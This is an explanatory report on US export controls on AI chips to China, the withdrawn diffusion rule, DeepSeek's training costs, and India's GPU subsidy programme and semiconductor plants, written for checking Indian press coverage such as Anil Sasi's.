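# Anil Sasi's reporting on AI chips and semiconductor geopolitics from India

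## Anil Sasi and the US–China chip dispute to the end of 2024

Anil Sasi is a senior journalist at The Indian Express, an English-language daily newspaper in India. Searches found no readable article on AI chips under Sasi's byline, and no profile giving Sasi's exact post, beat or earlier newspapers, so none of the claims or opinions below are Sasi's. The following account covers how the world gets its AI chips and how the United States began trying to keep the best of them from China, so that readers can check such reporting against it.

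A newspaper report on this subject usually includes claims from several people. A sentence without attribution is the reporter's own assertion. When a sentence ends in "officials said", the reporter vouches only that the officials said it. A joint byline doesn't show who wrote which part. Editorials give the newspaper's opinion and are normally unsigned. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia episode prods India to speed up its semiconductor mission* (2026) is an editorial, and it provides no information about Sasi because The New Indian Express and The Indian Express are different newspapers with different owners. Coaching firms also publish digests of Indian Express articles for candidates in India's civil service examinations. These digests call for caution because reducing an article to a few points can easily blur the line between what the reporter found and what a source alleged.

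### From design to machine

Most advanced AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. The American company Nvidia introduced the GPU in 1999 for computer games, as ABC News' *How Nvidia became an AI giant* recounts, and later worked out how to network the chips together for AI. GPUs suit both jobs because drawing a scene and running a neural network both require enormous numbers of small multiplications and additions. Most of these do not depend on one another's results, so a GPU can use its thousands of arithmetic units to do many of them at the same time.

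By February 2024 Nvidia was selling more than 70% of all AI chips (Fortune, 2024), and that June it became the most valuable company in the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Good hardware explains only part of this lead. Since 2007 Nvidia has also supplied CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its GPUs, so a laboratory that changes supplier has to rework and retest years of code.

Nvidia owns no chip factories, or "fabs". It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or contract chipmaker. According to lecture slides by Tiwari (2023), TSMC's revenue in 2022 was $75 billion, against $62 billion for Intel, for decades the best-known chipmaker. Customers can trust TSMC with their designs partly because it sells no competing chips.

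Only Samsung and Intel still try to match TSMC at the leading edge. A new fab of that class costs about $20 billion, and spending that much does not guarantee that it will be productive. Engineers raise the share of working chips on each silicon wafer by running huge volumes and correcting faults as they find them, so the foundry with the most orders learns fastest. Customers cannot easily switch, because a design fitted to TSMC's process needs substantial rework before another foundry can make it. The US government has long seen this dependence on Taiwan as a risk, and *US–China Tech Rivalry*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, traces the first Trump administration's efforts to bring TSMC to the United States. In 2020 the company announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona, but at the end of 2024 most of the world's leading-edge production was still in Taiwan.

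TSMC depends in its turn on a Dutch company, ASML. Fabs print circuits on silicon with light, a process called lithography, and the finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k, a factor for the quality of the process, is about 0.3 in good practice. The better of the older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12. (Names such as "7-nanometre process" are trade labels for a generation of technology and measure nothing on the chip.)

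To produce light of that wavelength, the machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass both absorb the light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML spent decades developing it with a few specialist suppliers, and no other company sells one. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export one to China.

The lithography barrier slows China's chipmakers but does not stop them outright. They can still print finer lines with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is how SMIC, China's largest foundry, reached the 7-nanometre generation. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so the method yields fewer good chips for the money.

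### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued rules that used several of these dependencies at once. Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, and the bureau would normally refuse it. The requirement also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology or software. TSMC uses these to make practically all its chips, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by ordering an equivalent chip from Taiwan. The rules also restricted chipmaking equipment for advanced Chinese fabs and barred Americans from supporting production there without a licence.

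The stated purpose of the rules was military. The bureau said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out surveillance that violates human rights. Business Standard also gives possible military use as the reason for the block on Nvidia's chips. Three weeks before the rules, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a wider aim. He said that in certain technologies it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Much of the later argument over whether the controls work depends on which aim people judge them by. For example, the controls could fail to hold back China's commercial AI and still make a military supercomputer slower and more expensive to build.

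The chip rule applied only to chips that met two conditions. First, a chip's computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the A100's speed.

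The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by making chips that missed one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 in the same way from the newer and much faster H100. The slower link was a handicap because developers train large models on thousands of GPUs that must constantly exchange intermediate results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model on H800s.

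### The controls of October 2023

The bureau closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition, so computing power alone, now called "total processing performance", triggered the licence requirement at 4,800. It also added a measure of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have exceeded the computing power limit by combining many small chips that each stayed under it. The new rules also covered chips in a band below the main threshold, depending on their density.

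Nvidia also designed a chip to fit the new limits, the H20, which Financial Express describes as built expressly to satisfy the export rules. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the lower band began. Its density, about 2.9, was below the 3.2 at which a chip with that much processing power would have needed a licence.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
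|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But it is quite good at running finished models, because the processor then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster. The 2023 thresholds applied to computing power but not memory, so the H20 could still be sold in China. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI in China, her department would control that chip the next day. Nvidia continued to sell the H20 there legally through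 2024.

According to Financial Express, Nvidia says that the controls do not work and that they help Chinese rivals such as Huawei. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, similarly argues that the controls kept leading-edge chips from China without holding back its AI. But for most of a year Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which had the full arithmetic power of the H100. What they built with it is therefore better evidence that the controls' threshold was badly set than of what happens when a country goes without such chips.

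### Allies, retaliation and India

The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment during 2023. The American equipment rules would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese suppliers had filled the orders. The Dutch restrictions covered some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Nandi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes these curbs as retaliation for the American chip controls and lists India among the countries affected. On 2 December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, but not on memory already packaged into a chip such as the H20. The next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

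India had little part in these decisions. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China to several dozen other countries, largely to stop chips reaching China through third parties, but India was not among them. At the end of 2024 an Indian company could still import Nvidia's best GPUs without an American licence, though it was uncertain how long that would last. Bhandari (2023), in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls*, had already asked how India should deal with such measures. India had few domestic alternatives because its first commercial chip fab was still under construction.

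## The US diffusion rule and DeepSeek, January to May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced an end to India's licence-free access to Nvidia's best GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with listed exceptions. Companies had until 15 May to comply. A week after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made many people doubt whether restricting access to chips could limit AI at all.

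### Three tiers and a quota

The bureau's earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from China's military, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to other countries. Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs, so the bureau reasoned that watching and limiting big purchases would let it influence where such models were built. It also wanted to catch Chinese companies that were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

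The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The first was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, whose companies could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The third was China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau, for which the bureau would normally refuse licences. The second was the rest of the world, including India. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were also in the second tier, and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that they would bitterly resent it.

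The bureau capped the chips it would license for each second-tier country from 2025 through 2027 at a total processing performance of 790 million. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same figure. The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. It could raise the cap by up to 100% for a government that gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* overstated India's quota threefold by describing the 50,000 as an annual limit, when it covered all three years.

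India could still have obtained more than the 50,000 chips its cap allowed. Each buyer could import chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A data-centre company could also apply to become a "validated end user". Chips bought by approved companies would not count against the country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Several companies could have been approved, and each could have had up to 100,000 H100s in India by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these limits to keep each company about a year behind the largest training clusters.

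Approved companies from the first tier, such as American cloud providers, had different limits. They could place up to 25% of their computing power outside the first tier, but no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A provider with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, more than the national cap.

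Because the limits were in processing performance, better chips would have used them up faster. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, estimated that a company allowed 100,000 H100s could deploy only 43,500 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The rule's own figures give nearly the same answer. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total processing performance of 36,000, and the company limit at the end of 2025 was 1,582.5 million:

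1,582,500,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 44,000

| Limit | Total processing performance (millions) | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Country cap with full increase | 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Approved second-tier company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
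| The same, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

### Who in India would have felt it

According to an April 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the predominant view in India was that the rule would make it harder for American firms to build AI infrastructure and develop models there. Both were aims of TRUST, a technology partnership the two governments had announced in February. An executive at an American chip company told Carnegie that India would soon exceed its cap, which for next-generation chips would be only about 17,000 GPUs. That figure implies chips about three times as powerful as the H100.

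Indian data-centre companies were also worried. Reliance, the conglomerate led by Mukesh Ambani, planned to build the country's largest AI data centre within 24 months using Nvidia's latest hardware. The lawyer Sajai Singh warned in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, that limited supply could stop such a project from growing and that licensing could add costs and delays. Outlook Business wrote that Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks, which were expanding into GPU rental, could fall behind American competitors.

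The economist Ajay Shah took the opposite view in Business Standard. He wrote that Indian firms could still rent servers abroad and that approved global companies could put 7% of their chips in India. He also described imports below 1,700 H100s a year as unregulated. At his price of $25,000 a chip, that would have let each firm buy $42.5 million of GPUs a year, far more than most Indian companies would want.

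"Unregulated" is a slight overstatement, though. The exemption applied only to chips sold directly to their eventual owner, and the seller had to get a certificate from the buyer and send it to the bureau. A small firm that normally bought through a distributor would have had to find another supplier or apply for a licence. But Shah's main point holds, since even the Indian government was seeking only 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs at the time, well within the national cap.

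Indian operators that wanted tens of thousands of their own GPUs had the most to lose. They could have applied for approved status, but that meant removing Chinese suppliers and meeting FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. Sahu and Rao pointed out that American cloud companies routinely meet this standard, while smaller Indian operators might struggle. They also thought it implausible that the US government would approve an Indian company without assurances from the Indian government. India would probably have had enough computing power under the rule, but American companies would have owned more of it.

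### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* reports similar reasons and welcomes the decision. It accepts that Indian companies could have obtained all the chips they needed under the rule, but argues that the rule would have harmed future flows of capital and talent.

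The rule's legal status was less clear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. But the rule had also absorbed part of an older requirement covering sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and exporters were unsure whether that part still applied. The bureau did not confirm that it did until 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On 26 August 2026, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules, still contained the 25%, 7% and 50% limits.

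### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released a model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems step by step. R1 came close to the best American models on many tests, and anyone could download it. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. Much of the alarm was about DeepSeek's stated cost of training V3, $5.576 million.

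The number comes from a simple multiplication. Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher at CSIS, set it out in testimony to the House science committee in 2025. V3's training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on H800s, the chips Nvidia had made to fit the 2022 controls, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for the final tuning. The company used 2,048 H800s, so the whole job needed about 57 days.

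Some people doubted that so little computing could produce so good a model, but the hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

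That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per GPU over the main run. An H800 can in theory do about 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. DeepSeek therefore reached about a third of the 16-bit maximum, which is good engineering but not extraordinary.

The $5.576 million figure leaves out many costs. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data, and it uses a rental price for chips. At Shah's price of $25,000 each, buying 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $51 million before buildings or networking. The figure also excludes R1's extra training, but DeepSeek put that cost at just $294,000 in September 2025.

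A fair comparison for V3's $5.576 million would be the cost of the final training run of a similar American model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He was arguing for tighter chip controls, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Even on his figures, V3 was several times cheaper, but the gap was far smaller than when people compared $5.576 million with an American company's entire AI budget.

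NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's policy think tank, repeated DeepSeek's cost figure as $5.6 million in February, adding "If these claims hold true". It suggested that proof of DeepSeek's claims could mark a point at which ingenuity beat financial might. The figure can't show that, because it excludes what the company spent on learning how to do the final training run.

### Had the controls failed?

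Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued on 29 January 2025 that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity was pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 offers some support for this. To cope with the H800's slow link, its engineers reserved part of each GPU to manage communication, so that data could move while the rest of the chip kept calculating.

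But the controls sped DeepSeek up only if it would have done worse with more or better chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought otherwise, telling a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Nvidia may also have contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency. Takshashila Institution's *The Logic of US-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that a US House committee found Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance.

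Allen saw "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry. He rejected a second claim, which commentators often conflated with the first, that developing and serving strong AI no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which Allen also wrote, partly attributes DeepSeek's success to failures in earlier versions of the controls. It argues that the controls can still slow China down, though not stop it, if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from producing a good alternative to Nvidia's chips.

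RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from another American research organisation, lists the gaps that DeepSeek exploited: legal sales of chips that matched American performance, smuggling, weak oversight of manufacturers such as TSMC, and rule updates slow enough to allow stockpiling. The evidence is strongest for legal sales, because DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Obtaining those chips did not require diversion, though an opinion piece in ThePrint, an Indian news site, blamed the controls for not anticipating the diversion of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

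The evidence on smuggling is more disputed. Allen testified that smugglers were moving H100s by early 2024. Business Standard's *DeepSeek Aids China Military, Evades Export Controls* (2025) reports that a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official was anonymous and Nvidia had an interest in the answer, so neither statement does much to resolve the dispute.

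Sahu and Rao repeat a report that DeepSeek used about 50,000 H100-equivalents to train R1, which would equal India's entire cap. The figure seems to be for all the chips DeepSeek had, not just those it used for R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including the much weaker H20.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in January that DeepSeek had bought most of its training chips while the sales were legal, and that the controls had only begun to have a real effect in October 2023. V3 was therefore weak evidence about the stricter rule introduced that month. Nvidia's newest chips had barely reached American data centres, so if the controls worked, the effect would show later, as American companies trained on chips that DeepSeek could not buy. Carnegie also observed that a company with efficient methods and many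 chips would do better than one with efficient methods and few, since it could run more experiments and serve more users.

DeepSeek posed a more awkward problem for the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders, which the bureau had set at a level it considered well below what training the most advanced models required. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a total processing performance of about 32 million, only a fifth more than the 26.9 million that any eligible buyer could import each year without a licence. With the 1,700 H100s this limit allowed, an Indian company that already knew DeepSeek's methods could have repeated the V3 run in about 68 days.

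## Chip sales to China and India's own supply, May 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so Nvidia could not avoid it by slowing the processor again. Takshashila Institution puts Nvidia's loss on unsold chips at $5.5 billion, which was the company's first estimate. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

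The halt lasted three months. In July, after a White House meeting with Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, the administration assured Nvidia and its American rival AMD that it would allow the sales, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. The two companies then agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to H20 sales. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about hidden access points in the chip, and Nvidia said there were none. The regulators also told ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to stop ordering it. By late August Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop making the H20. Its sales of the chip in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

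### The H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a far better chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the United States. In *Nvidia*, an opinion piece in India's Sunday Guardian, Thondup (2025) called this a strategic blunder that would help China's AI companies at America's expense. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), dates the formal change to 13 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

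The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with a total processing performance of about 15,800, or 6.7 times the H20's. Its 141 gigabytes of memory is more than either chip has. The January rule set a performance ceiling of 21,000, which allowed sales of the H200 but not the B200 or the rest of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. For each chip, the total computing power Nvidia sent to China could not exceed half of what it sold in the United States. The chips also had to enter the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before going to China. This let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

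Few H200s reached China at first. By February the United States had licensed a small number, but it was unclear whether Beijing would admit them. Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, reported in August that small batches had begun to enter. Nvidia then had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, ten times the number of H100s the diffusion rule would have allowed India over three years. For much of 2026, Beijing's import limits therefore held back these sales more than American export controls did. Beijing probably limited imports because each H200 a Chinese company buys takes an order away from Huawei.

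### Chips in other countries' data centres

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. A developer in Beijing can rent GPUs in Malaysia, send its program and data over the internet and download the trained model. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* described this trade in 2025 and cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that nearly half the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, would use AI processors.

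The confused end of the diffusion rule may have opened another route. CEO Insights India's *US Moves to Block Nvidia AI Chip Sales to Chinese Firms Overseas* reports that for nearly a year, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia may have been able to buy Blackwell chips outright. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces show what hardware a developer used, but not whether the developer smuggled it, bought it through a subsidiary or rented it.

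Some of the chips entered China illegally. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Computers With Company's Chips Are Being Smuggled* (Sruti, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged this to the US Senate in December. *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that some Chinese-owned firms based in the United States bought chips from Nvidia and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. The quantity smuggled is hard to establish because each resale makes the chips harder to trace.

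On 19 November 2026 the bureau extended its controls to renting. A week earlier, Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve GPUs because they feared that spying allegations around Nvidia would lead to new curbs.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works. Exporters need a licence for advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million:

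12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which come to about 32 million, so a company renting that cluster today would be well over the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. The rule also applies when an operator imports chips for one customer and later switches them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

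The word "know" is the weak point. In American export law, it includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't simply avoid asking. But a Chinese company that rents through several intermediaries may still be hard to identify.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies there. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the four Southeast Asian countries had served as transshipment networks. A week later, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (Gupta, 2026) cited a report that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let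 their orders ship.

### Whether the controls work

A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that the controls had barely slowed China, had done the United States considerable economic and geopolitical harm, and should be abandoned. The Takshashila Institution argues that when Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they put more effort into replacing them, and their success then takes revenue from the American industry. It cites Huawei's record research spending in 2025. But at least some of the substitution would have happened anyway, because Beijing had set targets in 2015 for making its own chips, long before the controls, and it turned away the H20 when Washington was willing to sell it.

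DT Next's *Ceding leverage*, by a former White House special adviser on AI, defends the controls. It argues that Chinese military suppliers prefer Nvidia's chips, and that American troops should not face weapons guided by AI trained on those chips. If the suppliers do prefer Nvidia's chips, the substitutes are still worse, and withholding the chips has some effect.

The rush to reserve GPUs before the November rule is firmer evidence that Chinese developers need these chips, because the companies were committing money. That need does not prove that Washington can keep the chips from them. Smuggling and renting show how much Chinese companies want Nvidia's hardware, and also how much of it they were still getting. The November rule is the first serious attempt to close the rental route, but it has been in effect for only two weeks, which is too short a time to judge it.

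IST asks what end state the United States wants from its controls and how it should measure success. The 2026 policy makes these questions hard to answer. An approved company can import H200s into China, while a data centre in Malaysia may need a licence to take delivery of the same chip if it serves the same company. One can defend this combination, since licensing lets officials see who gets the chips and rental had let Chinese companies use the more powerful Blackwells. But the policy now manages China's access, whereas the aim in 2022 was to keep as large a lead as possible.

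### What replaced the diffusion rule for India

India got no new quota. The bureau had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, so Indian companies continued to import GPUs without a licence, but for a year and a half they did not know what rules would follow. Elsewhere, Washington negotiated with each buyer separately. In November 2025, it authorised exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia (S&P Global, 2025).

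In early February 2026 India and the United States announced the framework of an interim trade deal. In their joint statement, they promised to significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data-centre goods. The statement did not specify a number of chips or commit Washington to exempting them from licences. That month India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. The Takshashila Institution points out that membership does not entitle India to a particular quantity of chips at a particular price. Mittal (2026), in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, found that the two governments did not lack strategic intent but had yet to solve practical problems.

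In July, *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) described a reported system in which Nvidia itself screens buyers to stop chips reaching China. One analyst expected India to be largely unaffected. Startups and smaller cloud companies could still face delays, since new firms have little history to show and smaller ones find it harder than large operators to document who will use their chips.

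The November rule gave India a firmer position by formally removing most of the diffusion rule and restoring the earlier list of countries that need licences. India was not on that list and is not among the five additions. The condition on data centres applies worldwide, so an Indian operator that wanted to rent more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence for its chips. Few Indian operators are likely to have such customers, because India has worked hard since 2020 to keep Chinese technology companies out.

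### How the IndiaAI Mission pays for GPUs

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion; a crore is ten million). Organiser's *Government accelerates IndiaAI GPU access portal as DeepSeek challenges AI compute norms* (2025) puts the GPU share at ₹4,563 crore, or 44%.

The Indian government mostly subsidises the rental of GPUs, though news reports often describe it as buying them. Private data-centre companies bid to offer GPUs at an hourly price, and the government admits the successful bidders to a common portal. Startups, researchers, universities and public agencies apply there for GPU time. The government pays part of the bill, usually 40%, and the data-centre company keeps the hardware.

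In the first round, in January 2025, companies offered 18,693 GPUs. ThePrint reported that about 10,000 of these were ready to use. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised users a price below ₹100 an hour. In a newspaper column, *GPUs are not interchangeable in the way the public conversation suggests*, Kumar later put the number of GPUs at 38,000 and the price of an H100 at ₹67 an hour (roughly 75 US cents), compared with two to four dollars on Amazon's cloud. If ₹67 is the price after a 40% subsidy, the full price is about ₹112. That is already low, so competition between the bidders accounts for much of the saving.

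At ₹67 an hour, the 2,788,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost an Indian startup about ₹187 million, or $2 million. Kumar writes that the government covers the whole bill for companies building large general-purpose models, and that the largest allocation, 4,096 H100s, went to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that trains models for Indian languages.

The same prices show how far the money goes. A 40% subsidy costs the government about ₹45 per GPU-hour, so ₹4,563 crore would pay for about a billion hours:

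45.63 billion ÷ 45 ≈ 1.01 billion GPU-hours

Running 38,000 GPUs all year takes 333 million GPU-hours, so the budget would last about three years. Kumar says the government aims to have 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. With that many in constant use, the money would run out in about 14 months, and sooner if many users paid nothing. Unless many of the GPUs sit idle, the mission will need a larger budget or a smaller subsidy.

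According to Business Standard (2026), the portal also considers eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed when prioritising applicants, and larger requests get an extra review. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, warned that a strict first-come, first-served system would favour some institutions over others. The startup executives and researchers the newspaper interviewed thought cheap computing was useful but unlikely to close India's gap in AI by itself.

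The Tribune notes that almost all of this hardware comes from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Kumar thinks the subsidy makes that dependence worse. Developers who learn on cheap Nvidia GPUs write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so a future Indian chip would have few programs to run. The Takshashila Institution proposes that the mission pay for open-source software that lets one program run on several makers' chips. This would cost much less than a chip factory, and India could start on it before it has its own GPU.

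### What India's chip plants make

The India Semiconductor Mission is older and much larger. The government launched the underlying programme in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore, about $10 billion, and offered to pay up to half the cost of an approved plant.

Most of the approved projects are packaging plants, which cut finished wafers from a fab into individual chips, then connect, enclose and test each one. A chip with "made in India" on the case may therefore contain silicon from a fab abroad. Packaging is skilled industrial work, but it costs far less than running a fab. The first four projects, which the cabinet approved in June 2023 and February 2024, show the difference in scale. The figures come from the India Semiconductor Mission and the cabinet's announcement on PMIndia, the prime minister's website.

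| Project | Type | Investment (₹ crore) | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Sanand | Packaging | 22,516 | 1,352 million memory units a year |
| Tata and Taiwan's PSMC, Dholera | Fab | 91,526 | 50,000 wafers a month |
| Tata, Morigaon | Packaging | about 27,000 | 48 million chips a day |
| CG Semi, Sanand | Packaging | about 7,600 | 15 million chips a day |

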